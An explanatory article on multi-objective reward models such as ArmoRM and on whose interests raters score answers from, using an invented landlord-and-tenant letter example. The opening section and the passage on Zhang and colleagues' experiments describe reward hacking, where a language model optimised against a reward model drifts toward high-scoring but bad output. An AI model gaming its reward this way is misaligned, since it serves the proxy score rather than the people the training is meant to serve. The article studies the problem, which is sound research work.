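# Attributes and standpoints in multi-objective reward models

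## How reward models with several scores work

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of another AI system, usually a chatbot or an agent built on a large language model. Developers use the scores to train that system to give high-scoring answers more often. Most reward models give each answer a single score. A multi-objective reward model gives it several, one for each attribute (a property such as helpfulness, correctness, safety or verbosity), and then combines them into one number because the standard training methods require one. Readers can tell from an attribute's name which property the raters judged, but not whether the raters had in mind the interest of the person asking, of someone else the answer affects, or of the public. Finding that out requires knowing where the scores come from.

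### From comparisons to a score

Reward models belong to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, lays out in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Next they train a reward model on judgments of answers. In the last stage the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise this quantity:

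average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r(x, y) its score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the one from the first stage, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. A language model trained hard to maximize its score drifts toward bad text that scores well, sometimes gibberish, a problem known as reward hacking.

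The judgments are mostly comparisons: a rater looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To get from picks to scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the fraction simplifies to

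P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 0.73, and a lead of three raises it to 0.95. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no probability. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers.

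Training adjusts the parameters to make the raters' picks as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts words, has been replaced with a small linear output layer called a head. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long vector, its final hidden state, and the head turns that vector into one score.

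### One head for each attribute

Converting ratings into comparisons discards how far apart the ratings were. Suppose raters gave one pair of answers a 1 and a 5, and another pair a 2 and a 3. Both pairs become "second answer preferred". Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) saw no good reason to discard this difference, so in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* they trained on the ratings themselves.

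The method is regression. A shared network, the backbone, turns prompt and answer into a vector f(x, y). Each attribute i has its own list of weights w_i, and its score is the dot product of w_i with that vector. Training minimises the squared error, summed over the attributes:

sum over i of (w_i · f(x, y) − rating_i)²

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the output has a scale of its own. It is an estimate of the rating that raters would have given.

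Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM this way, on top of Meta's Llama-3 8B. It is old, but papers still compare against it, and its design is unusually easy to examine part by part. It has 19 objectives, drawn from eight datasets. Five are from HelpSteer, where about 200 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Another five are from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings, and five more concern computer code. BeaverTails provides a true-or-false safety label. Three other datasets provide one overall score each, and the eighth, a small mathematics set, shares an objective with UltraFeedback.

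To merge the datasets, Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1, since HelpSteer's scale runs from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10. They kept objectives separate if they shared a name but had different raters and rubrics, so ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads. An answer from HelpSteer has only HelpSteer's five ratings, so the loss leaves out the other fourteen objectives.

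Wang and colleagues took the backbone from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and froze it. The heads therefore don't influence one another, and training them reduces to 19 ordinary linear regressions on stored vectors, which ran on a CPU. All 19 scores are linear functions of the same vector, which earlier training on pairwise preferences had already shaped.

### The verbosity correction and the gating network

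Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. A weighted sum with non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that nearly all its terms share, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a verbosity term from every score:

adjusted r_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that, across the answers in UltraFeedback, the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score.

Scalarisation then combines the scores into one. Wang and colleagues considered a fixed weighted sum too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. ArmoRM therefore uses a small gating network with three hidden layers to produce a set of 19 weights for each prompt. A final softmax makes the weights non-negative and ensures they sum to one. The gating network's only input is the backbone's vector for the prompt, so two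 answers to the same prompt are always scored with the same weights.

Wang and colleagues learned these weights from data instead of setting them by hand. They froze the backbone and the heads, then trained the gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten datasets of pairwise preferences. This last step therefore returns to comparisons. It fits the weights to the choices in those datasets, which leaves open what the weights mean for the people who made the choices.

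In an invented example, a user asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the answer recommends bleach in some detail but barely mentions ventilation. The reward model has three heads, and its verbosity head gives the answer a score of 0.50.

| Head | Raw score | λ | Adjusted score | Weight for this prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
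| Safety | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 − 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The final score is 0.48. The verbosity row is zero because removing a score's correlation with itself means subtracting all of it. A shorter, more careful answer might have raw scores of 0.50 for helpfulness, 0.90 for safety and 0.25 for verbosity. Its adjusted scores would be 0.40, 0.85 and 0, and it would win with a total of 0.63. If the gating network had instead produced weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, with no change to the heads, the first answer would have won by 0.53 to about 0.41.

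These gaps between scores are small, and a lead of 0.15 gives a Bradley–Terry probability of only 0.54. The training loss therefore multiplies the scores by a learned factor before applying the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues started that factor at 100.

### What the design was for, and what came after

Wang and colleagues wanted a score that people could understand and adjust. In their example, 40% of an answer's high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. If the score is split into parts, a developer can see this and put all the weight on helpfulness. With a single number, the developer may not notice until the chatbot has become long-winded.

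ArmoRM also scored well on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. It reached 89.0, against 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model on the same base and 89.3 for a multi-attribute model about forty times its size. It is less clear how easy ArmoRM is to interpret in practice, because the weights on its 19 scores differ from prompt to prompt. A developer can look up what counted for a given prompt, but no single set of weights describes what counts in general. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining the insides of reward models, deliberately does not reduce ArmoRM's gating network to one overall direction, on the grounds that any such summary would mislead.

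Later work kept the overall structure but changed its components. Dorka replaced each attribute's single output with a set of outputs that estimate the spread of its ratings, and had the gating network mix these distributions. He did this because a single number hides disagreement. An answer that some users find excellent and others poor may get a middling score. On RewardBench's four main categories, the new model scored 91.2, slightly above ArmoRM's 90.8. Developers can also use the estimated spread to train a chatbot to avoid answers whose lowest predicted ratings are bad.

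A bigger change is to train the pairwise head and the attribute heads together. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) does this because detailed attribute ratings are scarce, while simple preferences are plentiful. Its model has one Bradley–Terry head and several regression heads on a shared backbone. The loss is the sum of the two losses above, and both update the backbone, which ArmoRM left frozen. The two kinds of label need not cover the same prompts. After training, one can score responses with the pairwise head, the mean of the attribute heads, or both.

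Joint training improved the attribute heads most. With Mistral 7B as the base and about 20,000 attribute-rated answers, it raised their score from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench, a test that penalises sensitivity to style. With a gating network added, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 89.0 on RewardBench, about the same as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same attribute data (88.8) but below a 340-billion-parameter model (92.0). An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's 90.4 with roughly a sixteenth of the training data.

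Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. As they optimised a small language model harder against the joint reward model, its scores from a separate "gold" reward model kept rising. Several rival methods failed in at least one test. The gold judge was itself a trained model, so the test measures agreement with a better proxy rather than directly with people. The pairwise head alone did about as well as all the heads combined, which suggests that the benefit comes through the shared vector. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this, which shows that if attribute ratings generally rise with preference, a high pairwise score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. An attribute score in a jointly trained model therefore reflects more than the attribute ratings.

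### Fixed heads and written rubrics in 2026

Much of the field has since moved from trained heads to rubrics as a way of getting several scores. In this work, a rubric is a list of written criteria, often a new list for each prompt, and a language model judges the answer against each one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the shift in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and argue that explicit criteria give better training signals than a single learned score. The scores are still combined in much the same way. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, which is also the last step in ArmoRM.

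*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares sources of preferences by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. ArmoRM's preferences raised the model's score from 78.1 to 83.5 on one test of instruction following and lowered it from 77.3 to 76.0 on another. Checklists written for each instruction raised the scores to 84.1 and 78.6, and were the only source that helped on all five benchmarks. Trained reward models nonetheless beat checklists on RewardBench, which is a reason to be cautious about RewardBench scores. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar mismatch. ArmoRM still has the highest RewardBench score in its table, 90.4 against 86.1 for the paper's own rubric-writing model, but it trails that model on RM-Bench by 67.7 to 76.1.

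Large developers differ in how far they have moved away from trained reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping conventional single-score reward models for tasks that are hard to check automatically. Instead, the language model under training judges answers itself, guided by rubrics. For such tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps trained scorers alongside rules and language-model judges, because each fails in its own way. In *CONCUR* (2026), the reward for a writing task comes from both rubric criteria and a reward model's score. Fixed attributes can also be scored without trained heads. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a prompted judge rates five set dimensions from 1 to 5, and the reward uses their plain average.

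Rubrics have displaced fixed heads in some prominent training pipelines, but researchers still build heads when they need few resources and the attributes are known in advance. The model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, has a separate trained head for each objective on a frozen language model, much as ArmoRM does. Heads are also used in rubric scoring. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head on a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer meets a written criterion. When this head supplied the reward for training a language model on science questions, the language model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts, the score rose to 0.594, and judging took almost eleven times as long. The criterion's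 text is part of the head's input, so one head can handle any written criterion.

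## What an attribute is and what a standpoint is

A score from a trained head or from a judge with a written criterion measures some property of an answer, such as accuracy or helpfulness. For some properties, naming the property is enough to describe the score completely. For others, the score also depends on whose interest the rater had in mind, so a complete description has to include that person too.

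Take a landlord who asks a chatbot for a letter that will get a tenant to leave before the lease ends. Letter A overstates the landlord's rights, so that the tenant seems to have no choice. Letter B describes the law accurately and offers the tenant money to move. Here are some invented scores, from 0 to 1:

| Question | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| How well does it serve the landlord's wish? | 0.9 | 0.5 |
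| How well does it serve the tenant? | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| How accurate is it, judged for the landlord? | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| How accurate is it, judged for the tenant? | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The top two rows show ratings of helpfulness for two different people. The bottom two show ratings of accuracy, where changing the person makes no difference.

An attribute is the property of the answer that a rater assesses. A standpoint is the position from which the rater assesses it, and what fixes that position is whose wishes or interests the rater is trying to serve. A fully described score therefore has four arguments:

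r(x, y, a, s)

where x and y are the prompt and the answer, as before, a is the attribute and s the standpoint. For letter A, r(x, A, helpfulness, landlord) = 0.9 and r(x, A, helpfulness, tenant) = 0.1. The fourth argument is an addition to the usual notation. Papers on reward models write r(x, y), or r_i(x, y) for the i-th head, where i picks out a column of ratings in some dataset. Nothing in i identifies the person whom the answer was supposed to help.

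The standpoints that matter most for a chatbot are those of the user, a third party the answer affects, and the public. Here the landlord is the user and the tenant is the third party.

### The substitution test

An attribute needs a standpoint if its score can legitimately change when only whose interest counts changes, and the prompt, answer, attribute and scale stay the same. Accuracy does not need a standpoint. If one rater gives letter A 0.3 on the landlord's behalf and another gives it 0.7 on the tenant's, at least one of them has made a mistake about the law. Helpfulness does need one, because the two raters could give the letter 0.9 and 0.1 and both be right.

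An attribute depends on standpoint if a change of standpoint can change the correct score for at least one prompt and answer. A table of actual ratings can't settle this alone, because the test is about what competent raters could correctly answer. Raters sometimes differ on accuracy because one of them was careless. They often agree on helpfulness because the case is easy, as when a correct solution to an algebra problem suits the student and harms nobody. One good example is enough to show dependence, but independence has to be argued from what the attribute means, because it is a claim about every case.

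The rater's knowledge must stay fixed as well. A tenant who has read up on housing law may mark letter A down for an error that the landlord missed. But anyone with the same knowledge would have marked it down, whichever side they were rating for.

Reward models that learn from comparisons need a stricter version of the test because they use only score differences. A change of standpoint that raised both letters' scores by 0.2 would not affect these models, whereas a regression head would also learn a shift that left the order unchanged. Letter A's helpfulness score minus letter B's is +0.4 for the landlord and −0.5 for the tenant, so the change of standpoint reverses which letter is preferred. For accuracy, the difference is −0.6 from both standpoints.

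### One rater, several standpoints

A rater can judge from someone else's standpoint. For example, a lawyer who rents a flat can rate the two letters for a landlord who is a client. The economist John Harsanyi worked out much of what this involves. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), he separated a person's subjective preferences from their ethical preferences. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977) renamed these personal and moral preferences and explained the difference. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour. They need not be selfish, but most people's give more weight to themselves, their families and their friends than to strangers. Moral preferences are the ones people have in the possibly rare moments when they force themselves to be impartial, and by definition they give everyone's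 interests the same weight.

Harsanyi's example is a man who prefers capitalism because he is a millionaire under it and would probably be a badly paid official under socialism. That may be a reasonable personal preference, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. It would become one if he chose as though he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either system. He can still know that he is a millionaire, but he must try his best to disregard it. Harsanyi argues that a rational person who chooses this way will pick the system with the higher average utility.

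If the landlord and the tenant were the only people affected, an impartial rater would give letter A (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50 and letter B (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55, narrowly preferring B. Averaging assumes that a point on the landlord's scale is worth as much as a point on the tenant's, but the ratings don't guarantee this. A judgment for the public would also count people outside the dispute, such as later tenants who would receive letters like A. On Harsanyi's view, it would not count the state as a separate party with its own interests. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that his aggregation theorem, which reaches a sum of utilities by a different argument, builds moral evaluation only from evaluations for individuals.

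One rater can have two preferences about the same pair of letters, and could answer "Which is better?" with either. Lambert points out a similar difference between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). A label that records only that B won does not show which question the rater answered.

Paid raters have a further difficulty. They are usually neither the landlord nor the tenant, so their own personal preferences are of little use, and they have to judge as somebody else would. Harsanyi's name for this is imaginative empathy. The rater imagines being in the other person's position, with that person's tastes, education and values, and asks what they would then prefer. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, put this as a formula:

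U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

A_i is person i's position, R_i lists the psychological traits that shape i's tastes, and U_i is the utility i gets. The function V is the same for all people, so in principle every judge should reach the same answer about person i. In practice, each judge has only a rough personal estimate of V. Harsanyi expected occasional significant errors, particularly about people from a very different culture or social background.

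The same idea separates the rater from the standpoint in a reward model's training data. For a rater h,

label = r(x, y, a, s) + error of h

Raters who take the same standpoint try to estimate the same quantity, each with their own error, while a different standpoint changes the quantity itself. Harsanyi illustrates a rater's error with someone who hates seafood and judges a fish eater's pleasure by their own disgust. This person tried to take the fish eater's standpoint but slipped back into their own. If most raters err in the same direction, hiring more of them won't average the error away.

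Scholars disagree about how much a judge can learn through empathy. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) builds on Harsanyi's account but substantially revises it. Harsanyi doubted that he could ever tell whether admirers of some very esoteric abstract art enjoyed it as much as they claimed. Rating a letter for a tenant is much easier, because most people can imagine what it is like to risk losing a home.

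### Wishes and interests

The landlord's 0.9 for letter A measures how well the letter serves the landlord's wish to get the tenant out. Letter A is more likely to do that quickly, but it may still be bad for the landlord, because the tenant could take it to a lawyer and its false claims could prove expensive.

Harsanyi describes this gap as one between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are those shown in their behaviour, including any based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. A landlord with a manifest preference for letter A might have a true preference for letter B.

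Scoring a person's interests instead of their wishes can change the score, but the standpoint stays the same because the score still concerns the same person. The substitution test must also hold the choice between wishes and interests fixed, since comparing the landlord's wishes with the tenant's interests would mix two differences. In the example, the tenant's scores are supposed to be the same on either reading, because the tenant wants to stay or be paid to leave and would want the same after taking legal advice. The landlord's scores might differ between the two readings, so instructions to rate "for the landlord" need to specify which is meant.

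Harsanyi held that people's own preferences, corrected in this way, are the final test of what is good for them. De Vita rejects this in *Individual preferences and social justice*, arguing that a morality founded on satisfying preferences is very defective and that comparisons of well-being need a basis outside preferences. A developer can label scores by standpoint without taking a side. But what a user wants, what the user would want with better information, and what is good for the user can each get a different score, and a head called "helpfulness" might have learned any of the three.

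Some wishes also count from one standpoint but not from another. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when they survive full information and careful thought. If the landlord wants the tenant gone out of spite, letter A still serves that wish. A score for the landlord's wishes should therefore include it, though on Harsanyi's account a score for the public should ignore it.

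### Coyne's three roles for raters

Developers also need a reason to let a rater's judgment affect the model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to look at, and then the developers can overrule them freely. Raters may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers, and then it would be irrational for developers to ignore them. Or raters may have authority, meaning their decision gives the developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares raters in this last role to a small legislature. They would need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developers would probably have to consent to the arrangement.

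Each role requires a different way of collecting labels. In the table below, the last column applies Coyne's roles to the landlord's letter.

| Role | Suitable raters | How to check the labels | How to pool them | A question about the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or among raters | A single verdict is usually enough | Would our company call this letter harmful to the tenant? |
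| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | A single verdict is usually enough | Given what you know, would this letter leave the tenant worse off? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Neither kind of agreement is a good check | Keep the share of raters on each side | Would most people here think this letter treats the tenant badly? |
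| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither kind of agreement is a good check | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point | How much harm to the tenant should the chatbot be allowed to cause? |

All four questions are about harm to the tenant, but a developer could ask them about the landlord instead. The developer therefore chooses whose good the label is about (the standpoint) separately from why the label should count (the role, in Coyne's sense).

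Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the InstructGPT paper (2022) that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. Anthropic's researchers, in work from the same year, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for a wisdom-of-the-crowd effect, which looks more like evidence. "Jury learning", also from 2022, models each rater separately and has the developer choose which groups should decide and in what proportions. Coyne classes this as authority.

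Some combinations are contradictory. Raters can't have independent authority if the designers select them for agreement and overrule them when they deviate. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers want raters to track the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to arrive at the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random.

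When the instructions don't specify the rater's role, Coyne expects what he calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater given only those words can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own sense of the terms or the standards of the community. Different raters will choose different standards, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. The explanation is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual argument with a literature survey, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters.

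Fragmentation in Coyne's sense is a mixture of roles. The same reasoning applies to standpoints, though Coyne doesn't extend it to them. Suppose every rater knows that their job is to provide evidence about helpfulness. One rater thinks of the landlord and picks letter A, while another thinks of the tenant and picks letter B. Their labels conflict even though they agree about their role and the facts.

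Coyne's remedy is to split annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions, checks and pooling rule. A better pooling rule alone would not be enough, because the problem starts earlier, with the choice of raters and the instructions. Running separate pipelines costs more and leaves open how much each dimension should count when dimensions conflict. Coyne treats that as a further question to be settled by designers, evidence or authority.

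Coyne's dimensions are mostly attributes. For instance, he divides helpfulness by property, into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A pipeline for each part would still need to specify whether raters should think of the landlord or the tenant.

### Four attributes under the test

Coyne usefully sorts attributes by what makes a rating correct. Some standards hold regardless of what anyone believes. Others exist only because a community accepts them, and for some questions neither kind of standard determines the answer. This sorting helps with the substitution test, although the two don't match exactly. Most familiar attribute names cover more than one thing.

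Verbosity is the simplest case. A letter's word count is the same for everybody, but whether it is too long depends on the reader. The landlord might happily cut the paragraph in letter B explaining that the tenant can refuse the offer, though the tenant needs that paragraph most. A verbosity rating therefore depends on standpoint if raters judge whether the length is right, but not if they estimate length or detail.

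Correctness doesn't depend on standpoint as long as it means only that the answer's claims are true. Coyne's example is a medication dose, which is right or wrong no matter who is interested in it. But raters often want correctness to include completeness, and then they have to decide which omissions matter, which can depend on standpoint. For example, a letter that leaves out the tenant's right to refuse can still contain everything the landlord asked for. Judging how serious errors are raises the same problem. Suppose a letter gets both the tenant's notice period and the tax treatment of the landlord's payment wrong. Both parties should agree that it contains two errors, but they can reasonably disagree about which is worse. So a 0-to-1 scale for correctness is independent of standpoint only if the rubric specifies how much each kind of error lowers the score.

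Honesty is a harder case, because an answer can be honest towards one person and not another. Suppose the chatbot writes letter A and adds a note telling the landlord that the letter overstates the law. It has been honest with the landlord but has helped to deceive the tenant. "Honest towards the landlord" and "honest towards the tenant" are two attributes of the same output, rather than one attribute scored from two standpoints. An honesty attribute therefore has to specify an addressee, but it doesn't need a standpoint, because its value is the same whoever benefits. Even a landlord who is glad that letter A misleads the tenant has to admit that it does.

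Coyne holds that community standards determine whether something is offensive, and recommends recording the share of raters who find it offensive, because the variation in people's views is part of what the developer wants to know. If the attribute is "offensive to most tenants in this city", the score is a fact about those tenants, and the landlord has no grounds to dispute it. If the attribute is just "offensive", raters have to choose whose standards to apply. Raters who think of landlords may then score the letter differently from raters who think of tenants, without either group making a mistake.

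### Is every attribute already relative to someone?

One could object, based on these cases, that a separate argument for standpoint seems to add nothing because every attribute already has a person built into it. Helpfulness and offensiveness are always relative to somebody, and even the decision to rate accuracy reflects what somebody cares about.

The objection is correct as a point about notation. One can always replace the pair (helpfulness, tenant) with a single attribute called "helpfulness to the tenant" and write the score with three arguments. This loses no information as long as the name keeps both parts, but in practice it rarely does. For example, neither of ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads has a beneficiary in its name.

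Keeping attributes and standpoints separate also shows which scores should be equal, which a flat list hides. With four attributes and three standpoints, a flat list has twelve scores. If one of the attributes is accuracy in the strict sense, its three scores have to be equal, so ten scores are enough. Raters can then pool their accuracy labels across standpoints, and any consistent gap between accuracy "for the landlord" and accuracy "for the tenant" is a sign that the labels are wrong. None of this would work if every attribute varied with the standpoint, and the distinction between the two would then fail. It holds as long as there is one clear example of each kind, and there is, because helpfulness varies with the standpoint and accuracy does not.

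People's interests affect which attributes get a score and how much each one counts, but they don't have to affect the score itself. People rate accuracy because they care about it, just as hauliers weigh lorries because bridges have weight limits. The lorry's weight is the same for the haulier and the bridge's owner.

A more serious version of the objection comes from standpoint epistemology, which holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Coyne draws on it to argue that often only people in the relevant situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. If so, a tenant may see harm in letter A that a comfortable rater would miss. This means tenants make smaller errors when they estimate r(x, A, helpfulness, tenant), which is a good reason to hire them as raters. Once someone has pointed out the harm, the landlord can acknowledge it too.

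The objection does hold for some very broad ratings. "Overall quality" means almost nothing until someone specifies for whom and for what purpose, so there is no attribute to keep constant while the standpoint changes. The substitution test gives no result for such a rating until its rubric is more specific.

### Personas that stress an attribute

The opposite mistake is to vary the attribute and believe that one has varied the standpoint. Prompts that give a language model a persona make this easy to do, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show without intending to. Their subject is the autorater, a language model that judges other models' answers. Most autoraters learn to pick a winner, which hides disagreement, so Li and colleagues trained theirs to predict the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer answer B. They define the target as an average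 over the population of annotators:

p*(x) = average over annotators h of p_h(x)

Here x stands for the prompt together with both answers, and p_h(x) is the probability that annotator h prefers B.

Few datasets have enough human ratings per question to estimate such an average, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce about 110,000 labels. They randomly assigned it one of seven personas for each label. Six are specialists: a technical expert, a safety and privacy advocate, an empathetic communicator, a champion of concision, a seeker of nuance and depth, and a creative critic. The seventh is an everyday user with four times the weight, or 40% of the labels if the other six count equally.

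All seven prompts ask about helpfulness and accuracy, and each specialist's prompt adds an emphasis, such as factual precision, tone, brevity, depth or originality. The prompts for the champion of concision and the seeker of depth give different weight to length and detail, but the answer should serve the same person in both. The everyday user's prompt is closer to a standpoint, since it asks for the judgment of a regular person who wants a clear and satisfying answer. But that person is reading the answer for their own use, and the other prompts seem to assume the same kind of reader. The safety advocate's prompt mentions ethical responsibility, which might lead the model to take third parties into account, though it names none. None of the seven would reliably make Gemini rate letter A from the tenant's side.

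In one of the study's examples, a user asks how to get rid of a rash on the neck. One answer lists creams, aloe vera, tea tree oil and a dubious "rash shot", and breaks off mid-sentence. The other is a single sentence advising the user to see an allergist. The ten labels split evenly. A judge who wants detail could prefer the list and a judge who worries about safety could prefer the referral, but both would be trying to help the same person. An even split over the landlord's letters could instead mean that half the judges were thinking of the tenant.

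The training method works for whatever population supplies the labels, so none of this undermines it. Reinforcement learning reduced the error of a 9-billion-parameter autorater (the mean squared gap between its predicted probability and the target) from 0.126 to 0.076. Li and colleagues introduced the personas to widen coverage and reduce bias from any single prompt, and did not present them as a sample of affected parties. They also note that human annotators disagree partly because they trade off values such as safety and helpfulness differently, and the personas imitate that source of disagreement reasonably well. But it would be a mistake to read the resulting probabilities as the views of people with different stakes in the answer. A persona that changed the standpoint would keep the same list of attributes and name someone else to judge for, such as the tenant who will open the letter.

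## Whose interest the rating instructions name

Raters learn whose interests to consider, if at all, from the rating instructions. Instructions for helpfulness usually name the user, while those for safety cover harm to so many people that the score doesn't show who was at risk.

### HelpSteer2's six ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines used to rate its dataset of about 21,000 answers. These researchers, from NVIDIA, are not the Wang and colleagues who built ArmoRM. The raters, about 1,000 people in the United States, saw a prompt with two answers and gave each answer five ratings from 0 to 4 and a pass or fail for safety. More than 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, so raters were usually judging on behalf of a stranger they knew only from the prompt.

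| Rating | What decides it | Whose interest it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 if the answer fits the spirit of the request, 0 if it misses what the user wanted; also described as an "overall quality rating" | The user's wishes | Whether a wish still counts if granting it harms the user or someone else |
| Correctness | 4 if everything is true and no necessary detail is missing | Nobody's, though the user's request decides which details are necessary | How much each kind of error should cost |
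| Coherence | 4 if the answer is clear and consistent | Nobody's | Which reader has to find it clear |
| Complexity | 0 if a child could follow the language, 4 if it reads like an expert's | Nobody's | Whether the level suits any particular reader |
| Verbosity | 0 for the shortest answers, 4 for the longest, relative to what a user would expect | The user's expectations | What to do when users expect different things |
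| Safety | Fail for harmful content, promotion of illegal or harmful acts, any curse word, or stereotyping | That of individuals and groups in general | Who is at risk, and how badly |

The two descriptions of helpfulness can conflict, so two raters can both follow the guidelines and score the same letter differently. Letter A overstates the landlord's rights. Its author wanted the tenant out, and the letter is likely to achieve that, so a rater who follows the descriptions of the levels should rate it highly. A rater who thinks of helpfulness as overall quality could mark it down because it misleads the tenant.

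Correctness is more tightly defined. The request determines which details are necessary, so a letter that omits the tenant's right to refuse isn't marked down unless the landlord asked for that right to be included. This rule favours the landlord, but it gives raters a definite standard. Verbosity is defined more tightly still. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question counts as succinct, a "yes" with reasons counts as verbose, and two answers of equal length can get different ratings if their prompts called for different lengths. A high verbosity rating isn't praise, so the tenant's need for the extra paragraph in letter B doesn't affect it.

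The focus on the user goes back to the first version of the dataset, which ArmoRM learned from. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) described helpfulness and safety as the two main goals of alignment. They thought other researchers had already defined safety thoroughly, so they set out to break helpfulness into parts. Their reasons for choosing those parts concern only the person reading the answer. They included correctness and coherence because users need both to trust an answer, complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier work had found that it rises with human preference.

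While collecting ratings for HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA team and the company that supplied the raters clarified the guidelines for awkward cases. The team's two examples are whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Neither covers what a rater should do when the user wants something that is bad for somebody else.

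### What became of the safety ratings

HelpSteer2's raters gave six ratings, but its reward model has trained heads for only five of them, leaving out safety. The team's figures for agreement between raters also cover only those five.

For the original HelpSteer, the team trained a model to predict nine labels: its own five, plus quality, toxicity, humour and creativity from Open Assistant, a dataset built by volunteers. For HelpSteer2, they kept all nine outputs so that the older code would still run, but masked the first four and did not train them. Those four are presumably the Open Assistant labels. If so, the model has an unused output for toxicity and none for the pass-or-fail safety rating. The safety ratings could have affected the reward model only by influencing which examples stayed in the dataset.

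The same group later handled safety openly in that way. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered out tasks with harmful or illegal content, profanity or stereotypes before collecting preferences. Raters then compared the remaining pairs of answers on a single six-point scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and justified each choice in a sentence or two. This filtering removes the most obvious dangers to third parties, but it could easily miss the landlord's letters, which contain no violence or profanity. Any harm to the tenant would then count only if raters considered it in their overall preference.

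### Instructions in other datasets

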